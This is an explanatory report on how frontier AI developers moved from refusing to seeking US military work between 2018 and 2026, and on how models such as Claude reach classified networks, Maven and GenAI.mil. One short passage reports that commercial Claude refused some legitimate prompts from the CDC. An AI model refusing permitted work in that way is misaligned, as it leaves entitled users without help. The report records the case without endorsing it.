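# Frontier AI in national security and military work, and whether its release makes that use predictable

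## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, now run on the US military's classified networks. On 1 May 2026, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on those networks. The department, also known as the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Several leading developers once avoided or banned military work, and the question is whether people who watched them release their models should have expected military use.

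People who disagree about the claim often mean different things by "release", "military use" and "predictable". Defining these terms settles some of the disagreement, but not all of it.

### Why one product does so many jobs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised system, the targeting algorithm in a South Korean anti-tank missile. The missile's maker trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 frames of target images. It finds targets and cannot be instructed to do other tasks, such as writing a memo.

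A general-purpose model starts as a neural network, a large set of connected processing units in which each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to correct its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that contains a broad range of information. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on chosen material and rewards desired outputs. Engineers then build a system around the model, with a chat window, filters and software that lets it search the web or carry out a series of actions. ChatGPT is such a system, and GPT-5 is a model that has run inside it.

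One product can draft a memo, write code and sort intelligence reports because all three jobs take text in and give text out, the training material contains a great deal of writing of all these kinds, and the user picks the job by describing it in ordinary language. An analyst who wants to know which of 200 field reports mention a certain bridge is asking for the same work as a lawyer who wants to know which of 200 contracts contain a penalty clause, so nobody has to invent a military version first. Developers do adapt models for military customers, but they are adapting a general ability that already exists. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic, the company he heads and the maker of the Claude models, was the first to provide custom models for national security work.

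### What the developer keeps after release

Release means making a model available for use outside the organization that developed it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, through the cloud or a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. For the question of military use, it is enough to distinguish paid access, access for selected customers, and open weights, because these differ in what the developer can still do after release.

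Under paid access, the model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers use it through a website or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. *Structured access* (2022) argues that keeping users at arm's length from the system lets the developer restrict what they do and stop them from altering the model to escape the restrictions. The developer can turn a customer away, filter requests, change the model for everyone at once and close an account. It can also attach a usage policy, a contractual list of uses the customer agrees to avoid.

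How much of this control the developer keeps on a classified network depends on how the model is installed and what the contract says. *Structured access* ranks cloud services above software on the user's own hardware, because the developer loses control of software that runs there. A sealed government network is presumably closer to the user's own hardware than to a cloud service. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who defends Anthropic, says the company's Pentagon contract gave it no power to cut the military off from Claude suddenly.

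A developer can also release a model only to selected customers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a gradual version, in which a small group gets hosted access first and the developer can easily update or withdraw every running copy if something goes wrong. This kind of release gives the developer the most control, because it picks each customer, but those customers may include militaries. If the first customer is a defence ministry, the release and the military use are the same event, and there is nothing left to predict. The claim is therefore meaningful only when a developer released a model for other purposes.

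The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model without the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall the weights, that users can remove safeguards more easily, and that they can use the model where no one monitors them. The developer may still attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models, but it can't enforce them unless it finds out about a breach. A military can run such a model on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to outside networks. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can operate them in classified settings with no relationship to OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. The user gives up some capability. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report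 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### From the memo to the weapon

"Military use" covers nearly everything a large organisation does, as well as the things only an armed force does. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models for unclassified work, is an example of office use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok, the model of SpaceX's subsidiary xAI, to the portal. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, according to one official, staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

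For logistics and maintenance, Wood and colleagues describe systems that combine sensor readings with repair logs to predict when a part will fail, and others that plan supply chains or aerial refuelling. Much of this software is purpose-built and unrelated to frontier models, so a finding about one kind of "military AI" may not hold for another. The share of general-purpose models may grow, though. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) forecasts that within a few years militaries will adopt AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

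In national security work, frontier models were first used extensively for analysis and planning. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. Target selection is a small extension of this work. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), the Pentagon reportedly used AI in the Iran war to generate hundreds of target recommendations, locate and rank the targets, and assess whether striking them was legal. Part of that work ran on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command and targeting platform, which included Claude. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A person still approves the strike in these arrangements.

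Autonomous weapons, at the far end, select and attack targets without human input at the time. Simple ones have existed for decades, and US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center explains that the Pentagon's directive has senior officials review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and that broad human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may be enough to pass. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* how the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate, whether it uses AI at any stage of target selection, and, if so, which tools.

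The public dispute of 2026 concerned a small part of this range. Anthropic refused fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and by Amodei's account it accepted the rest, including lawful foreign intelligence. Domestic surveillance and foreign intelligence involve the same kind of task. A model that pieces together a foreign officer's movements from scattered records can do the same for an American citizen, and the difference is whose records they are and what law protects them.

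These uses are therefore hard to sort into distinct levels. Wood and colleagues note that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake, but the second is more dangerous because of what people do with its output. They conclude that an objection to one use need not apply to another. For example, the worry that a tired commander will defer to a ranked list of targets has little bearing on the use of AI for spare parts. Forecasts require the same caution, since Pentagon clerks' use of ChatGPT is no evidence that a frontier model will ever steer a missile.

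### Three claims and what would count against them

The weak claim is that some military will use a released model. Taken literally, it is nearly empty, since one officer using the model to write a memo would make it true. It is also hard to refute, because armed forces keep much of what they do secret, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that they aren't using the model. A frontier model that armed forces could obtain but chose not to use for years, whether because they distrusted it or because they had built their own, would count against the claim. The claim becomes worth testing when it specifies a use and a period, for example that some military will use a model to help choose targets within two years of its release.

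The middle claim is that the developer will itself become a military supplier, either directly or knowingly through an integrator. An integrator is a contractor, such as Palantir, that builds another company's model into a military system. The record at first seems to support this claim. Documents that Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, for prototypes with applications from logistics to "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of tools now on classified networks. The claim would be weaker if one developer sold frontier models to the public for years, turned down military contracts throughout, and stayed at the frontier, and it would fail if several did.

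Even if all four companies had signed, that would not show that release was the cause. All four had released models, so there is no company without a released model to compare them with. According to Warren, Reflection, one of the eight firms in the May 2026 agreements, had not yet publicly released a model. Reflection's case does not refute the middle claim, which is that release is sufficient for becoming a supplier, not that it is necessary. But the case suggests that something other than release, such as the state's demand or the developer's wish for revenue, may lead firms to become suppliers.

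The strong claim is that the state will set the terms of use. In practice this means an "any lawful use" clause, which replaces the developer's own list of exclusions and lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. It would count against the claim if a state wanted a particular use, the developer refused, and the contract continued with the refusal in it. Amodei says that the two uses Anthropic excludes had never been part of its Pentagon contracts, so something close to this did exist for a time. The strong claim must therefore be about the outcome after the state objects.

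The claim that the state sets the terms is also ambiguous, because it could be about the state's purchases as a whole or about a single company's model. If the state drops a developer that refuses its terms and buys from rivals that accept them, it has set the terms for its purchases but not for that developer's model. The Pentagon set out to do this with Anthropic in 2026, after designating it a supply chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. ABC News's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that judges let the designation stand in September. The technology writer Ben Thompson holds a version about the single company. According to Wiblin, Thompson thinks a developer of something as powerful as AI must accept a subservient position, or the state will try to destroy it.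 A developer that held to its conditions and prospered would refute Thompson's version, but it would not refute the more modest claim that the state will always find somebody who agrees. Only a refusal by all the capable suppliers at once, with the state giving way, would count against that claim.

Contract terms also give a government only partial control over the AI it uses. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited means to oversee the models and data that guide its decisions. Even if a government gets the clause it wants, it may still depend on the vendor for what the model can do.

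With open weights, the strong claim can hold even when the middle one fails. If a military downloads a published model, the weak claim is true. The military also uses the model on whatever terms it likes, which fits the strong claim. But the middle claim fails because the developer has supplied nothing under contract.

"Predictable" is a weaker claim than "inevitable". An outcome was predictable if a well-informed person at the time of release should have thought it likely. A single exception does not refute that judgment. The outcome alone does not prove it either, because almost anything looks foreseeable afterwards. What people knew and forecast before the contracts is better evidence.

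### Foreseeing and approving

None of the three claims is a recommendation. Wiblin accuses Thompson of sliding from a description of how powerful states behave, which Wiblin thinks may well be largely correct, to the prescription that a company should go along with it. Wiblin is a partisan in that dispute and the summary of Thompson is his, but the logical point does not depend on either fact. A state's probable punishment of a company for refusing does not establish whether the punishment is just. Establishing that requires a further premise about what states may rightfully demand, which has to be argued for separately.

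Expecting a military use of AI is separate from approving of it. Amodei regards most military use of AI as necessary to defend democracies but rejects two uses. A pacifist might make the same forecast as a general and deplore all of it. People can also make the opposite error, perhaps the more common one among those who build these systems, of assuming that a use will not happen because it is plainly wrong.

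Foreseeability does not excuse anyone. In the ordinary law of negligence, a person is liable for harm partly because a reasonable person would have foreseen it. If military use of a released model was predictable, its developer could have acted beforehand by changing the form of release, writing different contract terms or withholding the model, and so has more to answer for than a developer taken by surprise. The officials who choose the use remain responsible for it, however predictable their choice was.

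## How AI companies went from refusing military work to seeking it, 2018 to 2025

The Pentagon wanted commercial AI well before there were frontier models to buy. In 2017 it started Project Maven to apply machine learning to footage from military drones. The Intercept (2018) reported that the Pentagon asked bidders for software to help analysts interpret images from 1,100 drones, so that it could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract in September 2017 through an intermediary, ECS Federal, which kept Google's role out of public view. Google supplied computer vision software, which identifies objects in images, about five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

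### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March 2018. About 4,000 Google employees eventually signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, quoted in The Washington Times (2018), demanded that Google cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Fortune (2018) counted at least a dozen resignations, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the 18-month contract would end in March 2019 with no follow-on contract. According to Gizmodo's account of the meeting, she conceded that the backlash had driven the decision.

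Staff pressure led Google to give up Maven in 2018, although the commercial motive and the talk of international rivalry were already strong. Executives had played down the contract as worth $9 million, but The Intercept found that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Maven was also part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, a business that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body on which Google's former chairman Eric Schmidt sat, had compared the importance of winning the race to adopt AI with that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

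Google's refusal was narrower than its staff had asked for. In the AI Principles it published after the protest, the company promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". But it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Whether the pledge would have covered Maven itself is debatable, because software that labels objects in drone footage injures nobody but may well facilitate injury if a targeting team relies on it. The Intercept also reported that Google had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts. A careful reader in 2018 therefore had reason to expect Google to return to military work, at least on projects not closely tied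 to weapons.

Project Maven continued after Google left under pressure from its staff. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir quickly took over the contract, and they name Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a computer vision company, among the firms involved after Google left. This was substitution, in which a willing supplier replaces one that refuses. Toh and Mullins judge the programme's most consequential product to be the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns although taxpayers paid for its development. Palantir later gave other developers' models a way into the programme.

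### OpenAI deletes the words "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) compared this with the rewritten policy, which prohibited users from harming themselves or others and still gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". The policy now excluded certain acts within military work rather than the whole field. An army clerk who asked ChatGPT to summarise a procurement order would arguably have broken the old policy but not the new one.

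OpenAI gave two reasons, and they don't fit together well. Spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He then added that it wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update would make such discussions possible. The second reason explains the deletion better, since the deleted words were already easy to understand. The narrower restriction could also let OpenAI into the lucrative market for defence technology, as Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was already a large defence contractor that resold OpenAI's software.

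Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought OpenAI's new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety. Before OpenAI had a military contract, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the company could now support the infrastructure of military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined.

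The ban may not have kept soldiers from using ChatGPT. Two days after the policy changed, The Intercept reported that it had reviewed custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform and found signs that US military personnel were already using them for paperwork. The year before, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. The weak claim thus seems to have come true for ChatGPT within 14 months of its release, and probably while OpenAI's policy still forbade military use.

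By October 2024 OpenAI was arguing openly for national security work. OpenAI (2024) published its position on the same day that the White House issued a memorandum intended to "catalyze needed change" in the government's approach to AI and national security. The company wanted democracies to stay in the lead in AI, and it wanted to help set the norms for using AI in national security. It saw the memorandum as an opening for more work, and mentioned logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. It still prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

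### Anthropic and Meta make exceptions

Anthropic and Meta kept their general prohibitions but made exceptions for government users. Anthropic made its exceptions in June 2024 and explained them in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Its contracts with selected agencies would allow legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. Anthropic said it made the exceptions because governments have their own missions and legal powers, and it suggested that early warning could leave time for diplomacy.

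Anthropic's general usage policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allows the company to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic has no mechanism for disclosing the exceptions it grants. Readers cannot tell from the published policy alone what an intelligence agency is free to do with Claude.

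Anthropic then reached classified networks through Palantir. On 7 November 2024 the two companies announced, together with Amazon Web Services, that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software on accredited servers. The announcement promoted the product's benefits, citing faster analysis, better-informed decisions and, in the words of Palantir's technology chief, "decision advantage". In February 2026 Amodei gave a political reason, writing that Anthropic had "worked proactively" to bring its models to the Pentagon because he believed in arming democracies with AI. He was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time and had reason to stress his company's loyalty. But the record of 2024 fits his account, since Anthropic wrote its exceptions before the Palantir agreement and presented both as its own choice.

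Meta made a larger exception. Mobile World Live noted that the terms for its Llama models prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In early November 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Some of the work was mundane, such as Oracle's software for aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI, another contractor, was adapting Llama for planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Scale AI's work was clearly military, so whether the prohibition applied now depended on who the user was.

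Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, appealed to patriotism and to competition with China, which he said was investing heavily to leap ahead with open-source models. He also expected a single open-source standard to emerge worldwide, as happened with Linux and Android, and wanted it to be American. Fortune (2024) suggested that the main point of the post was perhaps to establish Meta's own version of open-source AI as the correct one. Meta could have had both patriotic and commercial motives. It had a commercial interest in the spread of Llama, and having the US military as a user would presumably help it answer the charge that publishing weights endangers national security.

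### Closer to weapons

In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, agreed to work together on defences against drones. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that they would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats to detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal ones in real time. The companies said in their announcement, which appears in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), that their purpose was to protect US and allied personnel from attack.

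OpenAI's policy still ruled out destroying property and developing weapons. If "respond" includes shooting a drone down, the partnership is hard to reconcile with that policy's wording unless OpenAI reads it as allowing an exception for defence. The partnership also resembles an arrangement Suchman had described eleven months earlier, in which a developer contributes to a fighting system but maintains that it does not make the weapon.

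The political climate favoured such deals. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir and Shield AI Partner on AI-Enabled Military Aircraft* (2024) said two other defence technology companies were taking advantage of the incoming Trump administration's enthusiasm for firms with Silicon Valley backing. But the turn towards military work began before the election. OpenAI deleted its ban and Anthropic wrote its exceptions under President Biden, whose White House issued the October memorandum, and Fortune was discussing Meta's announcement on 5 November, the day Americans voted.

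### Google drops its pledge

Google kept its published pledge longer than OpenAI had kept its ban. On 4 February 2025, it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that the list had still been online on 30 January. In its place, Google promised human oversight, testing, and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". According to Google's *Responsible AI*, the company would assess specific work by whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The 2018 principles had applied almost the same test to technologies with a material risk of harm, but they listed weapons separately and ruled them out regardless of benefit. After February 2025, weapons work was subject to the same test as other work.

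In the post, Google attributed the change to AI having become a general-purpose technology on which countless organisations build, and to a global competition for leadership in it. Google also called on democracies to lead, guided by freedom and respect for human rights, in a sentence nearly identical to one OpenAI had published the previous October. A Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck about weapons and surveillance, so people outside the company could not tell which weapons work it would now accept.

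The employees who had forced Google to withdraw from Maven had less power by this time. One of those who resigned in 2018 said that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that after the Maven protest Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In 2026, about a thousand people, a quarter of the number who had signed over Maven, signed a letter against Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, but the company went ahead. Nolan adds that, unlike in 2018, Google could say its competitors had accepted similar terms.

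### The awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The office called its approach "commercial-first". It wanted the companies' technology and expected the partnerships to improve the companies' understanding of what national security agencies need.

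A month earlier, OpenAI (2025) had announced a contract with the same office and the same ceiling, as the first partnership of its new government business. It mentioned health care for service members, programme data and cyber defence, all within its usage policy. The Pentagon's notice, quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*, also mentioned "warfighting".

OpenAI had also recruited a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy and put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. At a public event with Nakasone in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to, was proud to, and really wanted to engage in national security.

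The inclusion of xAI shows how much the Pentagon wanted several suppliers. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that xAI's model, Grok, had recently produced a run of racist and antisemitic comments. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had also fallen out with President Trump, who had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. xAI still received the same contract ceiling as the other companies.

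In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic was planning further exceptions after the award. Customers such as the Pentagon would be able to use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. Claude, which had previously only analysed foreign intelligence, would also be able to make recommendations about it, and government users could generate war games and military training material. The source said wider use had become safe because frontier models were more capable and reliable. If the report is right, Anthropic was considering how to permit more uses in the months before its dispute with the Pentagon over two exclusions.

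### How far money explains the change

The awards were small compared with the revenue of the largest recipients. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* gives OpenAI's annualised revenue as $10 billion in June 2025. The contract's $200 million ceiling is 2 per cent of that, even if the Pentagon spends it all in one year. OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown by $4.5 billion in the preceding six months, more than twenty times the ceiling. For Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the sum is close to negligible. It would have mattered more to Anthropic and xAI, which were smaller businesses.

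A company may accept a small contract because larger ones could follow, as Google expected with Maven. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and interviewed some of them. The firms regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite contracting rules they found slow and rigid. Bowne serves in the US armed forces and wanted to help them buy from such firms, and people who object to military work may have been less inclined to take part. But he completed the thesis in February 2023, before any of the 2024 policy changes, so it is evidence that much of the industry was interested in Pentagon work while the best-known developers still had bans or pledges in place.

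Money and rivalry with other states cannot fully explain the reversal, because both were present when Google withdrew in 2018. The power of Google's staff had since changed, and so had the product. Maven called for software to do one military job, which employees could object to. The 2025 awards were for military use of models that the companies were already selling to everybody, so no engineer had to begin by building something for a drone programme. OpenAI later gave a partly similar explanation in its 2026 principles for national security work, attributing "an evolution in our approach" to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats around the world.

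Each company that loosened its restrictions on military use probably also made it easier for the next to defend doing so. By February 2025, Google was still holding to its pledge after OpenAI had deleted its ban and Anthropic and Meta had written exceptions into theirs. This influence is an inference from the order of events, and the companies did not cite it in their announcements.

The American record supports the middle claim, that developers become suppliers, but more weakly than the number of companies suggests. These developers watched one another, competed for the same engineers and sold to the same government, so they are closer to one case than to five independent ones.

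### Developers outside the United States

Companies elsewhere would make a better test. Mistral, the leading French developer, has agreed to supply its models to the French armed forces, as the middle claim would lead us to expect. But this is an example of the same reversal only if Mistral had earlier refused military work.

Agreements between allied governments and American developers are weaker evidence, because they involve the same few companies. OpenAI, for instance, presents its programme for other countries as a way to build an international coalition around "U.S.-built democratic AI". A purchase by Britain or another ally shows that American companies' willingness to do military work extends to America's allies, but not what a British developer with its own frontier model would do if the Ministry of Defence asked for it.

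## How a commercial model is put to work inside a military

When the Pentagon made its four awards in July 2025, one recipient, Anthropic, already had its model Claude in use on classified networks. Claude is also the best-documented case of how a commercial model gets onto such networks, because Anthropic sued over the supply chain risk designation and the judge had to establish how the arrangement worked. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cover most of that process. Much of the evidence for them came from Anthropic, but the government had a strong incentive to contest it and mostly did not.

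### Approving the company and the computers

An intelligence analyst can't paste a secret report into the public version of ChatGPT or Claude, because the text would go to computers the government has not approved for secrets. The government approves the company and the computers separately.

The company needs a facility security clearance before it can support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors for the Pentagon, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

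Federal agencies rely on FedRAMP, a shared security review of cloud services. Its High level is for unclassified data whose loss or exposure could do severe damage. The Pentagon adds its own Impact Levels, of which Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified material. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude at FedRAMP High and at Levels 4 and 5. According to the court's order, these are the highest certifications for unclassified work. Levels 6 and 7 cover classified information up to the secret level (The Washington Times, 2026), and the May 2026 agreements are for networks at those levels.

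Anthropic went through these stages out of order. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, before the June 2025 authorisation. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Claude's wide use in the Pentagon to Anthropic's deal with Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations. A developer can thus reach secret networks through an approved integrator without first building an approved service of its own.

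The deal also gave Anthropic a long lead over its rivals. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems in February 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Vincent quotes him as saying that the model might have been one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier".

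Security approval shows that a system can protect data, but it is little evidence that the model's answers are good. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test the answers separately each time Anthropic supplies a new Claude model. They give the model prompts that mimic real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds minimal transparency about the Pentagon's use of AI in warfighting, including how safe and effective the systems are, so outsiders can't easily judge the evaluations.

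### Claude Gov

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Only part of the protection Anthropic gives the commercial version of Claude carries over. Anthropic trains the commercial model to follow human values and intentions. It also runs software to detect, in real time, activity it considers harmful, and this software can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's behavior.

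The third protection is the usage policy, and Anthropic wrote a looser one for the Pentagon. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. This confirms part of what an unnamed source had told Axios the previous October about Anthropic's plans. The policy's two exclusions, for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, were only contract terms. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

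A government customer might want its own version of a model because the commercial version can refuse some of its prompts. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A public health agency presumably has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but safeguards designed for the general public can't easily distinguish its staff from somebody planning an attack. An intelligence service would run into such refusals far more often.

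Once the Pentagon has installed a model, that copy does not change. In a March 2026 memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change anything, Anthropic must train a new model and hand it over, and the Pentagon must approve the replacement.

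Wiblin's claim that Anthropic could not suddenly cut the military off therefore holds for the technology as well as the contract. A developer can choose its customer and withhold the next model, but it has no control over the copy already in use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement for the company's own classified deployment, in which engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will work alongside the government. They could presumably see more of how the military uses the model than Anthropic could.

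### What a language model adds to Maven

A model on a closed network has no information about the current state of a war until the integrator connects it to military data. In a typical design, the user types a question, and the integrator's software searches for relevant records that the user has permission to read. The software adds those records to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The model can also return an instruction, such as a request for another search, which the software carries out. The model's weights don't change during this process, so it can use yesterday's reports only if the software supplies them again.

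The Maven Smart System is the best-known platform of this kind in the US military. It shows intelligence reports and feeds from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared map. Computer vision software descended from the original Project Maven marks objects that look like vehicles or missile launchers. A user checks the mark and proposes the object as a target. The platform then helps staff match the target with an available weapon and send the proposal to a commander for approval. Staff used to do much of this in separate programs and move the results between them by hand. Combining the steps in one platform probably accounts for a good part of the reduction in staff that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reported, and much of that gain doesn't need a language model.

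A language model adds the ability to work with text and take requests in ordinary language. Vision software may find a launcher in a photograph but can't read forty pages of reports on the unit that owns the launcher. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet* describes the prototypes of July 2025 as tools that would read classified data, reason across it and produce recommendations inside Maven and Advana, another Pentagon platform.

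Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, is quoted in the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026) as saying that much of modern warfare consists of people behind monitors in command centres, making complicated decisions about confusing situations. AI can help them, she said, by summarising information or looking at surveillance feeds. When a model summarises forty reports on a unit, the reader still has to make the judgment about that unit. If the same user asks the model which of ten units matters most, the answer is advice about targets, even though the software and the data haven't changed.

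Because the platform supplies the data, the map and the sequence of approvals, the integrator can replace the model inside it. Michael said in September 2026 that Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". He said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending his department's break with Anthropic, so his account is weak evidence about the models' quality, but it is better evidence that Palantir could change the model without rebuilding Maven.

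Other integrators combine models and platforms in the same way. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Pentagon had chosen Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a planning tool for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Scale AI supplied the applications, Microsoft the language model technology, and Anduril its Lattice software platform. Thunderforge was meant to help planners analyse their options and to automate parts of their work.

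A headquarters needs people as well as software to adapt these tools to its work. Agile Defense, a contractor working with the commands that defend North America, trains staff to use Maven and helps them build and refine their own AI workflows, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Agile Defense to prototype embedded AI engineering model for NORAD, USNORTHCOM*. Maven also has users outside targeting. Army contracting staff, who buy supplies and services, practised with a simulation of it during an exercise, as the title of the U.S. Army's *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise* indicates.

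### GenAI.mil

Most military staff will use frontier models through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had adopted it, according to a GeekWire figure cited in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), though "adopted" could mean anything from a single login to daily use.

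Officials had promised at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but the dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI's product went through months of security testing first (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are now all approved at Impact Level 5, so staff can use them with sensitive but not classified material.

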